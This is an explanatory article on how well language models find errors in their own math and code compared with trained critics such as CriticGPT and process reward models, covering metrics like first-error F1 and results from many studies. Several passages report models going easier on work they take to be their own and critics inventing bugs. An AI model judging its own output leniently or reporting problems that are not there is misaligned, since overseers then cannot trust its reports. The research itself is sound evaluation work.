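# Trained critics and process reward models compared with self-critique at locating errors

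## What locating an error means and how it is scored

Language models make mistakes in the proofs, calculations and computer programs they write. One bad line can make everything after it wrong, so people who use or train these models want to know which line contains a mistake, as well as whether there is one. Self-critique, in which the generator (the model that wrote the solution) checks its own work, takes the fewest resources. The alternative is an error localizer, a separate system that reads the solution and points to the mistake. The two most studied kinds are critic models, which write comments on faulty passages, and process reward models (PRMs), which score every step for correctness. Models often miss errors in their own work that separate systems find, and there are several competing explanations for this. Testing them requires care, because "finding an error" covers several different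 tasks and researchers measure success in different ways.

### One faulty solution, four outputs

Take this problem: find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, a test set of mathematical solutions in which experts marked the errors, reproduce a small model's attempt. Shortened, and with the steps numbered from zero, it runs:

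- Step 0: Cosine repeats every 360°.
- Step 1: 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2: Since cos θ = cos(180° − θ), cos 208° = cos(−28°).
- Step 3: Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

This points to n = 28. The right answer is 152. A checker could respond to the attempt in four ways:

| Output | What it would be here |
|---|---|
| Verdict | The solution is wrong. |
| First-error index | 2 |
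| Critique | Step 2 uses a false identity: cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ. At θ = 30° the two sides of the claimed equation have opposite signs. |
| Correction | cos 208° = cos(360° − 208°) = cos 152°, so n = 152. |

A model can succeed at one of these four levels of detail and fail at another. A checker that guesses will get many verdicts right but few indices. A model can also produce the correction by solving the problem afresh, without noticing the error in step 2.

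Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models on the verdict, the critique and the correction as separate tasks. They found no clear trend of critiques catching up with verdicts as models grew, and concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not put into a critique. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, tested finding a mistake separately from fixing it. The models they tested were poor at finding mistakes but could usually fix a mistake when told where it was. According to *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), models struggle to locate the error in a student's solution even when given a reference solution.

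A model can also correct an error without pointing it out. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in the working of reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, and found that the models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the planted error. Scoring the corrections would count these cases as successes, but scoring the critiques would count them as failures.

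Asking a model for an explanation and a fix can change its verdict on whether a program is correct. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked models whether a program met its requirements, sometimes requesting only a yes or no and sometimes also an explanation and a fix. The models gave more wrong verdicts when they were asked for all three.

### What each checker receives and returns

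In self-critique, the generator receives only the problem and its own solution, without test results, a reference answer, or any hint that something is wrong. Its weights are the same as when it wrote the solution. It can return any of the four outputs, depending on the prompt.

A critic model receives a question and an answer and returns text. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, which was trained at OpenAI to review code. CriticGPT quotes a passage from the answer and attaches a comment to it, so its critique shows both where the problem is and what it is. General-purpose models can also act as critics without special training. Zheng and colleagues prompted them to go through a solution paragraph by paragraph and finish with the index of the earliest error. Free text is harder to score than an index because one critique can contain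 a real bug, a hallucinated bug (a problem that is not in the code) and a nitpick (a true but trivial complaint).

A PRM receives the problem and a solution already divided into steps, and returns one number per step with no explanation. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained theirs to predict, at the end of each step, whether that step is correct. A single pass over the solution yields all the predictions. A cut-off is needed to turn them into an index. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses a typical rule, in which the first step that scores below 0.5 is the predicted error, and if no step does, the whole solution is predicted to be correct. For example, scores of 0.98, 0.97, 0.12 and 0.35 for the cosine attempt would give index 2. With a higher cut-off, the same PRM flags more steps, both correct and incorrect.

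A checker is doing self-critique if, at the time of checking, it has the same weights as the model whose work it checks. If its weights differ, it is a separate localizer, even if both models started from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a model partway through its training). McAleese and colleagues started CriticGPT and the ChatGPT models they compared it with from the same checkpoint, but CriticGPT counts as separate because its later training changed its weights. Such pairs allow a same-base comparison, in which two checkers differ only in what they learned after pretraining.

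### Why only the first error counts

Step 3 of the cosine attempt, cos(−28°) = cos 28°, is true but useless, because the −28° came from the false identity one line earlier. Annotators could reasonably disagree about whether step 3 is an error, and the same is true of almost every line that follows a mistake. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a solution that finds x = 2 where x should be 3 and then does faultless algebra on the wrong value. They therefore ask only for the first-error index, which is the position of the earliest error, or −1 if every step is correct. Tyen and colleagues' annotators stopped at the first wrong step for the same reason.

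Lightman and colleagues argue that when there is no answer key, deciding whether a solution is correct already amounts to looking for its first mistake, so recording where that mistake is takes a human labeller little extra work.

When only the first error is scored, a checker gets no credit for finding a second, independent mistake. This convention also suits programs poorly, because bugs in code need not come in any logical order. For CriticGPT, human raters judged whether a critique had caught a particular known bug.

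Some researchers score every step instead. *AudioProcessBench* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, counts a later step as wrong only if it introduces a new error, adopts an earlier error as a factual premise or actively reinforces the mistaken line of reasoning. This rule is workable but leaves much to judgement. For example, it is debatable whether carrying −28° forward in step 3 above counts as adopting the error.

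### Two accuracies and their harmonic mean

When each solution is labeled with the index of its first wrong step, scoring usually uses two numbers. Accuracy on faulty solutions, a, is the percentage for which the checker names that step. A checker that recognizes a solution as faulty but names a different step, even an adjacent one, gets no credit. Accuracy on fully correct solutions, b, is the percentage that the checker marks as error-free. "Fully correct" means that every step is correct, not just the final answer. This distinction matters on hard problems. In the most difficult part of ProcessBench, 51.8% of the solutions that reached the right answer contained a wrong step.

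The headline figure is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, which researchers call F1:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

One PRM in the ProcessBench results located 48.0% of the errors in faulty solutions to competition problems and passed 90.1% of the correct solutions. Its F1 is the harmonic mean of these two rates, 2 × 48.0 × 90.1 / (48.0 + 90.1), or 62.6. This is below their ordinary average of about 69 because the harmonic mean is closer to the lower rate.

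F1's pull toward the lower of the two accuracies matters most when they are far apart. On the hardest problems, a small programming model in the same study almost never reported an error, so it passed 98.3% of correct solutions but located only 0.9% of errors. An ordinary average would give it 49.6, which makes a useless checker look mediocre, while its F1 is 1.8. If a and b are the two accuracies, F1 equals 2a multiplied by b/(a + b). That fraction is always below 1, so F1 can never reach twice a, and the same holds for b. A checker that reports errors in nearly every solution therefore also scores low. Another small model located 32.0% of the errors on those problems but passed only 0.8% of the correct solutions, and its F1 was 1.6.

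Models with the same mid-range F1 can differ widely in how often they report errors in correct solutions. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, in their 70-billion-parameter versions, both scored 46.7 on a set of Olympiad problems, but Llama 3.1 reported errors in roughly 30% of the correct solutions and Llama 3.3 in about 6%. A user would quickly notice that difference, so the two accuracies that make up F1 are worth reading separately wherever researchers report them.

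In September 2026, *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) still used this definition as its primary metric. But other measures have similar names. The "Balanced F1" in *Reasoning Jury* (2026) combines the share of wrong steps that a checker flags with the share of correct steps that it does not flag. It is counted over individual steps, so it is not comparable with a ProcessBench score.

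### False alarms and false acceptances

"False positive" means different things in different papers. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), which deals with software security flaws, a false positive is a reported bug that does not exist. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), it is a wrong solution that the verifier accepts. These are opposite mistakes, because a positive result is a bug for a bug-finder but an acceptance for a verifier. A paper's subject doesn't reliably show which meaning it uses. Jin and Chen study code review, but their false positives are buggy programs that the model accepted. Lightman and colleagues use the term for a solution that reaches the right answer by wrong reasoning.

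Plainer names avoid the problem. A false alarm is correct work reported as wrong. A false acceptance is wrong work passed as correct.

The false-alarm rate on fully correct solutions is 100 − b, or 9.9% for the PRM in the worked example. The false-acceptance rate is lower than 100 − a, because the 52.0% of faulty solutions on which that PRM failed include some in which it flagged the wrong step, as well as some that it passed as correct. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a test of logical and scientific reasoning, separates failures on faulty solutions into those where the checker flags a step before the real error and those where it reaches the real error but does not flag it.

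Neither accuracy depends on how common errors are, but the ratio of located errors to false alarms that a user sees does. If the same PRM checked 1,000 solutions, 100 of them faulty, and performed as it did on the test, it would locate 48 of the 100 errors and raise about 89 false alarms on the 900 correct solutions.

### Four explanations of the self-critique gap

A model has a self-critique gap when it finds fewer errors in its own work than a dedicated system finds in that work, or than the same model finds when researchers present the work as someone else's. The gap has at least four possible explanations, and each predicts something different.

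The simplest explanation is missing knowledge. A model that has learned the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ) will write step 2 and mark it correct on rereading. If this is right, the model cannot recognise the error no matter who wrote it, so changing the stated author should make no difference.

The model may instead know enough but lack training in critique. Tsui (2025) points out in *Self-Correction Bench* that common collections of training conversations contain almost no examples of a writer stopping to correct a mistake. If the model lacks practice, critique training should improve it. Comparing versions of the same base model with and without this training tests that explanation, but training on marked solutions may also teach some mathematics, which complicates the comparison.

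A third possibility is leniency, where the model could see the error but goes easier on text it takes to be its own. Researchers test this by keeping the text fixed and relabelling its author. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) moved a byte-identical wrong claim from the model's own thoughts into a user's message, a tool's output or a memory record. Tsui placed the same error in either the model's turn of a conversation or the user's. Because relabelling also changes where the text sits in the conversation, Tsui draws conclusions only about conversational role, not authorship. Chen and colleagues score a success only when the model explicitly names and rejects the claim, so a model that reaches the right answer without doing this still fails.

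The generator and the checker may share their mistakes. Two models with similar training could find the same bad arguments convincing. If so, a dissimilar checker should do better than an equally able similar one. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared models checking their own solutions, solutions from models in the same family, and solutions from unrelated models. The effect of similarity is hard to isolate because an unrelated checker that does better may just be a stronger model.

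| Explanation | Relabel the author | Train the same base model in critique | Use a dissimilar, equally able checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | No change | Little change, unless training supplies the knowledge | Helps only where that checker knows what the generator does not |
| Missing training in critique | No change | Clear improvement | No advantage over a similar checker |
| Leniency towards own work | More errors found | Improvement only if training removes the leniency | No advantage over a similar checker, since neither is the author |
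| Shared mistakes | No change | Little change, if the mistakes survive training | More errors found than with a similar checker |

The explanations in the table's rows can overlap. A false belief that two models share is both missing knowledge and a shared mistake, and *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, lists both gaps in knowledge and shared blind spots as reasons for failed self-correction. The cause can also vary by error. A model might overlook an arithmetic slip because it is lenient and a misused theorem because it lacks the knowledge to spot the mistake, so how much each explanation accounts for may depend on which errors an experimenter chooses. Errors that researchers insert are easier to control than natural errors, the ones a model makes unprompted, but they may be errors the model would never have made.

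## Models asked to find mistakes in their own reasoning

The earliest evidence that models are bad at checking their own work came from errors that arose naturally in their answers. In 2023 several groups reported that language models gave better answers after reviewing a first attempt. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, reran some of these methods and found that much of the gain came from using an answer key.

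### Gains that needed the answer key

RCI and Reflexion follow much the same routine. The model answers a question, reviews its answer for problems, and answers again using the review. In the original experiments, the routine stopped as soon as an answer matched the correct one. A model could then change a wrong answer to a right one but never a right answer to a wrong one, so its score could not fall. On a multiple-choice test, even random guesses among the remaining options would raise the score.

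Huang and colleagues ran the routine for up to two rounds, with and without the answer key. They call the version without the key intrinsic self-correction, in which the model critiques and then revises its own answer. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems, and CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Model and test | First answer | Reviewed with the key | Reviewed without the key |
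|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Part of GPT-3.5's sharp drop on CommonSenseQA probably comes from the request to review. Huang and colleagues note that several wrong options look relevant to the question, so a model asked to reconsider may switch to one of them. They also tried three wordings of the request on GPT-4-Turbo, including one that said the answer might be either correct or incorrect, but none improved its GSM8K score, which fell from 91.5% to between 90% and 91%. On the 200-question sample, the best wording lowered the score by only one question, so the result for this model is better read as a lack of improvement than as harm.

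When GPT-3.5 reviewed its GSM8K answers, it kept 74.7% of them. Among the rest, it changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Huang and colleagues concluded that models cannot properly judge whether their own reasoning is correct. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it measured final answers and not whether the model had identified the wrong step.

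Other reported gains came from extra computation or better instructions. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. With nine responses per question, GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% on GSM8K using debate, but 88.2% using a majority vote over separate answers. In a writing task, models had to include 20 to 30 given concepts in a text. An earlier study reported that reviewing raised coverage, the share of concepts included, from 44% to 67%, but its first prompt did not make clear that the text must include every concept. When Huang and colleagues added this requirement, coverage started at 81.8% and fell to 75.1% after reviewing.

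Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*. They consider a test of unaided self-correction fair only if the model gets no extra information for the review and researchers put as much care into the first prompt as into the review prompt. They found no major study that met these conditions and showed success on general tasks, except for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. If a model lists politicians born in New York, for example, it can check each name separately. Self-correction also worked with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, and after large-scale fine-tuning, often on more than 100,000 examples.

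Kamoi and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck is producing feedback, since models can revise their answers well enough when the feedback is reliable. They recommended that researchers measure the feedback directly, for instance by how accurately a model detects errors, which one group had already done.

### Finding measured apart from correcting

Tyen and colleagues built BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of 2,186 solutions that Google's PaLM 2 Unicorn wrote one numbered step at a time. The solutions cover five tasks: sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as people swap them, logical deduction, multistep arithmetic, and closing a sequence of brackets. In one solution, the model has to sort "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity", but leaves out "hypochlorite" in the fourth step.

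People easily agree on these mistakes. At least three annotators without special expertise marked each trace in the first four tasks, and their agreement was 0.979 or higher on a scale where 1 is perfect. A program labelled most of the bracket traces. In the four hand-marked tasks, the researchers chose the traces so that 85% had a wrong final answer.

They then asked five models for the first-error index, with three worked examples in the prompt, and counted only exact matches. The researchers used three ways of asking:

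- Show the whole trace and ask for the number of the wrong step.
- Go through the trace and ask for a yes or no on each step.
- Go through the trace and have the model reason about each step before it answers.

GPT-4 did best, with overall accuracies of 39.80%, 52.87% and 43.40% for the three methods in that order. Unicorn, checking traces it had written itself, reached 24.65% at most. It was also poor at the coarser job of telling whether the final answer was wrong. Calling every answer wrong would score 78 on the measure used for this, and Unicorn beat that in only one of 15 combinations of task and method, with 78.29.

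The overall accuracies don't show how much results varied by task or how often GPT-4 reported mistakes in error-free traces. When GPT-4 reasoned about each step, it scored 90.67% on shuffled objects and 10.33% on logical deduction. On the bracket task, it located 7.37% of the errors when it saw the whole trace, and passed 98.41% of the error-free traces. When it reasoned about each step, it located 43.91% of the errors but passed only 13.79% of the error-free traces. Tyen and colleagues suggest that every extra question gives the model another chance to report a mistake. Asking only for a yes or no on each step was the best compromise on this task. This method located 40.81% of the errors and passed 78.57% of the error-free traces, for an F1 of about 54, compared with roughly 14 for the whole-trace method and 21 for the method with reasoning.

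### What the location is worth

To test correction separately, Tyen and colleagues told Unicorn the location of the first mistake in its own trace. They cut the trace just before that step and had Unicorn write the step again with some randomness. If the new step matched the old one, they had it generate another, up to a limit of eight. Unicorn then wrote the rest of the solution as usual. For comparison, the researchers did the same from a randomly chosen location.

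| Task | Right answers lost, true location | Wrong answers repaired, true location | Right answers lost, random location | Wrong answers repaired, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 11.1% | 23.5% | 15.6% | 11.8% |
| Shuffled objects | 6.7% | 43.9% | 6.7% | 20.4% |
| Logical deduction | 11.4% | 36.9% | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Arithmetic | 0% | 18.0% | 8.9% | 10.6% |
| Brackets | 6.8% | 18.1% | 15.9% | 5.2% |

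Backtracking can lose right answers even when it is given the true location of the mistake, because it also redoes traces that reached the right answer despite a mistake. These loss rates are based on few cases, and the 11.1% for word sorting is five traces out of 45.

Giving the true location clearly helps, but giving a random location led to between 29% and 59% as many repairs, so a good part of the gain comes from having a second attempt. Unicorn also left more than half of the wrong answers wrong on every task, so the title's claim that models can correct errors once they know the location is only partly true. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) add in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* that the repairs are perhaps unsurprising, because continuing from a correct beginning takes no ability beyond the one that produced the solution.

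Whether backtracking improves accuracy also depends on how often the model is right to begin with. At the rates for shuffled objects, it would raise a model with 50% accuracy to 68.6% but lower one with 99% accuracy to 92.8%. At these rates, backtracking helps only if the model's initial accuracy is below about 87%.

Real localizers sometimes name the wrong step, so Tyen and colleagues simulated localizers with different accuracies. For most tasks, the share of wrong answers fixed exceeded the share of right answers made wrong once the localizer's accuracy reached about 60 to 70%. GPT-4's best overall accuracy, 52.87%, is below that range.

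### A small classifier against the model that wrote the traces

Tyen and colleagues also trained a separate localizer by fine-tuning PaLM 2 Otter, a much smaller model than Unicorn, to judge whether a step is correct given the problem and the steps before it. For each task, they trained it only on the other four tasks. Because Unicorn wrote the traces, comparing the two models is an early direct test of a separate localizer against self-critique.

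| Task | Otter classifier | Unicorn, whole trace | Unicorn, best of three methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 22.33% | 11.67% | 16.33% |
| Shuffled objects | 37.67% | 18.00% | 55.67% |
| Logical deduction | 6.00% | 6.67% | 38.00% |
| Arithmetic | 26.00% | 22.00% | 23.67% |
| Brackets | 33.57% | 10.98% | 17.91% |

Tyen and colleagues highlight the classifier's advantage over whole-trace prompting on four of five tasks, but whole-trace prompting is a very weak baseline. On word sorting, Unicorn passed all 34 error-free traces and located one of the 266 errors, so nearly all of its 11.67% accuracy comes from traces with no error to find. The classifier got 67 traces right. At most 34 of those were error-free, so it located at least 33 errors, a real improvement but still a small share of the 266.

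The classifier beats Unicorn's best method on three of the five tasks and loses badly on the other two. This comparison favors Unicorn, since a user would not know in advance which method works best for each task. If Unicorn has to use one method throughout, its best average over the five tasks is 24.65%, compared with 25.1% for the classifier. A much smaller model with some training in finding errors therefore roughly matched the generator on kinds of problem that were not in that training. Neither was accurate enough to be useful for backtracking. The classifier's best result, 37.67%, is far below the 60 to 70% range.

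The test cannot show why the classifier kept up, because Otter and Unicorn differ in size as well as training, and Tyen and colleagues give no score for Otter before fine-tuning. They also warn that Unicorn's results on its own traces are probably biased, and they leave to later research how judging one's own work differs from judging another model's.

### Reasoning models on their own finished answers

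None of the models in that test was a reasoning model. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reused the bracket traces for a 200-question task and included reasoning models. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, found the first mistake in 8% of cases, compared with 55% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 56% for DeepSeek-R1, which are. Training in long reasoning seems to have helped a great deal with this kind of error-finding. But PaLM 2 wrote the traces, so these scores measure how well the models find another model's mistakes rather than their own.

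Reasoning models have done less well on their own mistakes. In *RiddleBench*, Halder, Saji and colleagues (2025) had QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, judge 768 of its own flawed solutions to logic puzzles. It flagged 17.3% of them, accepted 67.7%, and ran out of its thinking allowance of 8,192 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) on the remaining 14.9%. It flagged 44.1% of DeepSeek-R1's flawed solutions, and Halder and colleagues attribute the difference to a bias towards confirming its own work. A simpler possibility is that QwQ-32B could solve some of the puzzles DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, whereas it had failed on every puzzle in its own set. Both sets contained only flawed solutions, so the test doesn't measure how often QwQ-32B flags correct ones.

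In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to recent olympiad-level problems, mostly proofs, and experts marked all 1,860 steps. Each model then judged the steps in all three models' solutions. Gemini caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in either of the other models'. It also approved 92.86% of its own correct steps, compared with 85.09% of GPT-5's. Gemini may be lenient toward its own work, or its errors may be hard to see, since GPT-5 also caught the fewest errors in Gemini's solutions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved most steps regardless of which model had written them.

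All three models generally labelled a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that checking is easier than solving. But this is a low bar, because a model that approved every step without checking would label correctly exactly the steps it had written correctly, making the two shares equal.

The wording of the request still affects how well a model locates errors. When Pandit and colleagues asked Gemini to label every step instead of giving the number of the first wrong one, its first-error F1 over all the solutions rose from 52.5 to 62.8. Several weaker models did worse with the same change.

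Samanta and colleagues got more encouraging results in the most direct successor to Tyen and colleagues' experiment. They had eight open models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, write solutions one step at a time, locate their own first error and restart from the step before it. This improved accuracy by 20–40% when an answer key was used to identify the wrong solutions, and there was still a net gain without the key. The models located errors more reliably in solutions written in steps than in continuous text, and the advantage grew with model size.

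Samanta and colleagues credit the step-by-step structure with overcoming the limitation that Tyen and colleagues found, but structure can't fully explain the better result, because Unicorn also wrote its traces in separate numbered steps. Two other likely reasons are newer models and the answer key, which means the model doesn't have to decide whether there is an error at all. Samanta and colleagues name that decision as the main remaining difficulty.

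Reasoning models also review their answers without being asked. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight of them and found that most reflection after a first candidate answer only reaffirmed it. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. Reaffirming an answer makes sense when it is correct, so failed answers are a better test. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1's checks after answering fixed only five failed answers, all by changing the formatting.

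Self-critique no longer reliably lowers scores, as it did for Huang and colleagues, but the gains are small. *BiVerify* (2026) tests Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, on five sets of competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite stayed at 36.5%, and the version that reasons before answering rose from 37.6% to 41.2%, a gain of about six problems if the total was about 170, as the percentages imply. On the hardest set, the reasoning version fell from 12% to 8%. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), one round of self-critique raised the accuracy of o3-mini and o4-mini by 2–5% on 40 problems, or one or two problems each. Gains this small could be due to chance.

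Training seems to improve self-checking more than prompting does. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained small models to check their own solutions, and they became much more accurate at it. They also got better at checking another model's solutions, so they had not just learned the quirks of their own work. This agrees with the exception that Kamoi and colleagues made for fine-tuning.

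Agents that carry out tasks on a computer can run what they write, which gives them outside information and takes their checking beyond self-critique. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten agents on command-line tasks. They tried to verify their work in 99.5% of runs, and accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first complete attempt and the final one. They still missed many errors and repaired only about half of those they detected. The models that repaired a larger share of the errors they detected also had higher final accuracy, with a correlation of 0.98. Ten models are too few to establish a cause, but these agents seem to be limited by their ability to repair errors as well as their ability to detect them.

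## CriticGPT: a critic trained on deliberately inserted bugs

CriticGPT allows a closer comparison with self-critique than Tyen and colleagues' classifier, because it started from the same checkpoint as ChatGPT, whose code it reviews.

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI built CriticGPT to point out bugs to the people who rate ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT learns partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. A rater who overlooks a bug may reward it, and bugs get harder to see as models improve.

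### From planted bug to trained critic

The researchers started with ChatGPT's answers to real programming questions. They kept answers in which at least half the lines were Python and extracted only the largest block of code from each. Contractors then inserted a subtle bug into many of these programs, a step called tampering.

In one example, a user asks for a function that makes a list of n empty lists. ChatGPT's code creates each inner list separately. The contractor changes it to `[[]] * n`, which looks equivalent but makes n references to a single list, so adding an item to one adds it to all.

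After inserting a bug, the contractor described it as if they had caught it in a code review. They also had to check that a current critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both models and the researchers to find. The researchers updated the critic twice during the months of data collection, so the data includes many bugs that ChatGPT sometimes missed and many others that an early CriticGPT sometimes missed.

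The same contractor then compared three model-written critiques of the tampered program with their own description of the bug. They rated each of the four from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the inserted bug, missed any clear and severe problem, or contained a nitpick or a made-up problem. They also ranked the four by overall quality. Contractors tended to overrate their own descriptions, though they occasionally found a model's critique more helpful.

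The rest of the training follows the method used for ChatGPT. A reward model, which is a language model that outputs a single score, learns to predict the contractors' overall rankings. The critic then writes critiques, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the critic's weights in small steps to make high-scoring critiques more likely. The critic therefore learns to write what a contractor would probably prefer. Catching the bug affects training only through that preference, as do accuracy, completeness and brevity, which contractors were instructed to favour.

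ChatGPT's code already contains many bugs, but inserting more deliberately means that the person ranking the critiques knows what is wrong with the program. With unfamiliar code, a contractor may be unable to check an obscure claim, may not notice a serious bug that every critique missed, and may judge the critiques by style instead. Contractors agreed with one another less when they compared critiques of unmodified code. Critics trained only on unmodified code also did far worse on both inserted and naturally occurring bugs, in a test judged by GPT-4 rather than people. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the inconsistent rankings produced a worse reward model.

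"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" describes the large majority of CriticGPT's training data as tampered. But dividing the reported token totals by the mean lengths gives about 7,300 tampered programs and 5,700 unmodified ones, which suggests a more even split. Either way, the dataset is small compared with the pretraining data for a model of this size.

### Force Sampling Beam Search

Reinforcement learning produced a cautious critic that wrote short critiques. To get longer ones without retraining it, the researchers added a search procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search (FSBS), which builds several drafts at once and keeps extending the best. It works by forcing the model to highlight and comment on more passages:

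1. Add the marker that opens a highlight, so that the model has to quote part of the program and comment on it. Sample four continuations.
2. Score the four critiques with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Remove the signal that ends each of the two critiques, along with any closing paragraph that has no highlight. Add the opening marker again and sample four continuations of each.
4. Continue scoring, keeping two and extending them until there have been four rounds of sampling.
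5. Choose one critique from all those produced in any round.

The first round produces four critiques and each of the other three produces eight, which makes 28. The final choice is the critique with the highest value of

reward-model score + length bonus × number of highlights.

Suppose one critique has two highlights and a reward-model score of 1.5, and another has four highlights and a score of 1.1 (these numbers are invented). With a length bonus of 0.1 per highlight, the totals are 1.7 and 1.5, so the shorter critique ranks higher. With a bonus of 0.3, the totals are 2.1 and 2.3, so the longer one does. Changing the bonus therefore makes the critic's output longer or shorter, while the reward model still penalises padding.

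The researchers tried four values of the bonus, which gave CriticGPT an average of two, three, four or five highlights. Unless they specify otherwise, their results for "CriticGPT" use the setting that averages four highlights. They call the version without the search "RL only". Some of their best-known results come from this version and some from the version with the search.

### How often it finds the bug

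McAleese and colleagues tested the critics on two sets of faulty programs. The first contains inserted bugs held out from training. The second contains human-detected bugs, which occurred naturally in ChatGPT's code and were noticed by an earlier rater. The inserted bugs are more severe on average and harder for people to find. The human-detected bugs include only errors obvious enough for a rater to have caught.

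CriticGPT caught the largest share of inserted bugs, followed by ChatGPT, and human reviewers caught far fewer than either. The researchers chart the rates without giving exact numbers, but every version of ChatGPT and CriticGPT appears to have caught between 60% and 90%. The reviewers were contractors from the pool that OpenAI used for training ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. Their reviews contained fewer comments than the models' did, which the researchers consider the main reason the reviewers caught fewer bugs. Reviewers also sometimes didn't know a particular library, and some of the bugs were very hard.

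For human-detected bugs, the researchers report how often contractors preferred one critique to another, counting a tie as half a win.

| Comparison on human-detected bugs | How often contractors preferred the first | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against people | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| People helped by CriticGPT against people alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

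The abstract of the CriticGPT paper uses the often-quoted figure of 63% for the comparison with people, while OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), uses it for the comparison with ChatGPT. The reported intervals are narrower than the usual 95% ones. At 95%, the range for CriticGPT against ChatGPT would be roughly 57% to 69%, so the advantage is real but moderate. Contractors were judging overall quality, so they could prefer a critique for its style or for leaving out nitpicks even if both critiques found the same bug.

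Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, compared with 62.8% on naturally occurring bugs. The gap is partly because inserted bugs are hard for people to find, but CriticGPT also had the advantage of training on bugs of this kind.

The researchers compared the benefit of critique training with that of using a bigger model. They trained models of many sizes, up to the scale of GPT-4, and measured how often each missed an inserted bug. Bigger models missed fewer, with or without critique training. Extending ChatGPT's trend suggests that a prompted model would need about 30 times the pretraining compute to match RL-only CriticGPT. The researchers call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes the trend continues well beyond the largest model they trained, and it applies only to inserted bugs.

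RL-only CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that the critic had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time.

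The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, whereas the 6% seems to cover all answers rated flawless. Part of the difference could therefore come from the critic identifying the worse answers, which is useful but different from helping a person see an error. Some contractors may also have wrongly lowered a rating, since OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make mistakes after seeing hallucinated problems. At 24%, a contractor would have to read about four of these critiques to find one substantial problem.

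### Hallucinated bugs and nitpicks

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the known bug, but also more likely to include something false or trivial. Similarly, McAleese and colleagues found that models that hallucinated bugs more often also caught more real ones. Catch rate alone is therefore weak evidence of which critic is better.

CriticGPT's critiques were more comprehensive than ChatGPT's, meaning that they less often omitted a clear and severe problem, and they contained fewer hallucinated bugs and nitpicks. They still contained many more of these than critiques written by people, and the researchers describe the absolute rate as quite high. These ratings are less dependable than the catch rates, because contractors agreed less about whether a critique contained a hallucination or a nitpick than about whether it caught the known bug.

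People who used CriticGPT fell between the two. They started from its critique and could delete, edit or add comments. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and had fewer hallucinations, a combination that no FSBS setting could match. They often deleted comments but seldom added any, so the process adds little of what people would have found independently. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a later test of code-review agents, pooling the separate findings of people and the best agent raised the share of bugs caught from 71.9% for the agent alone to 82.1%.

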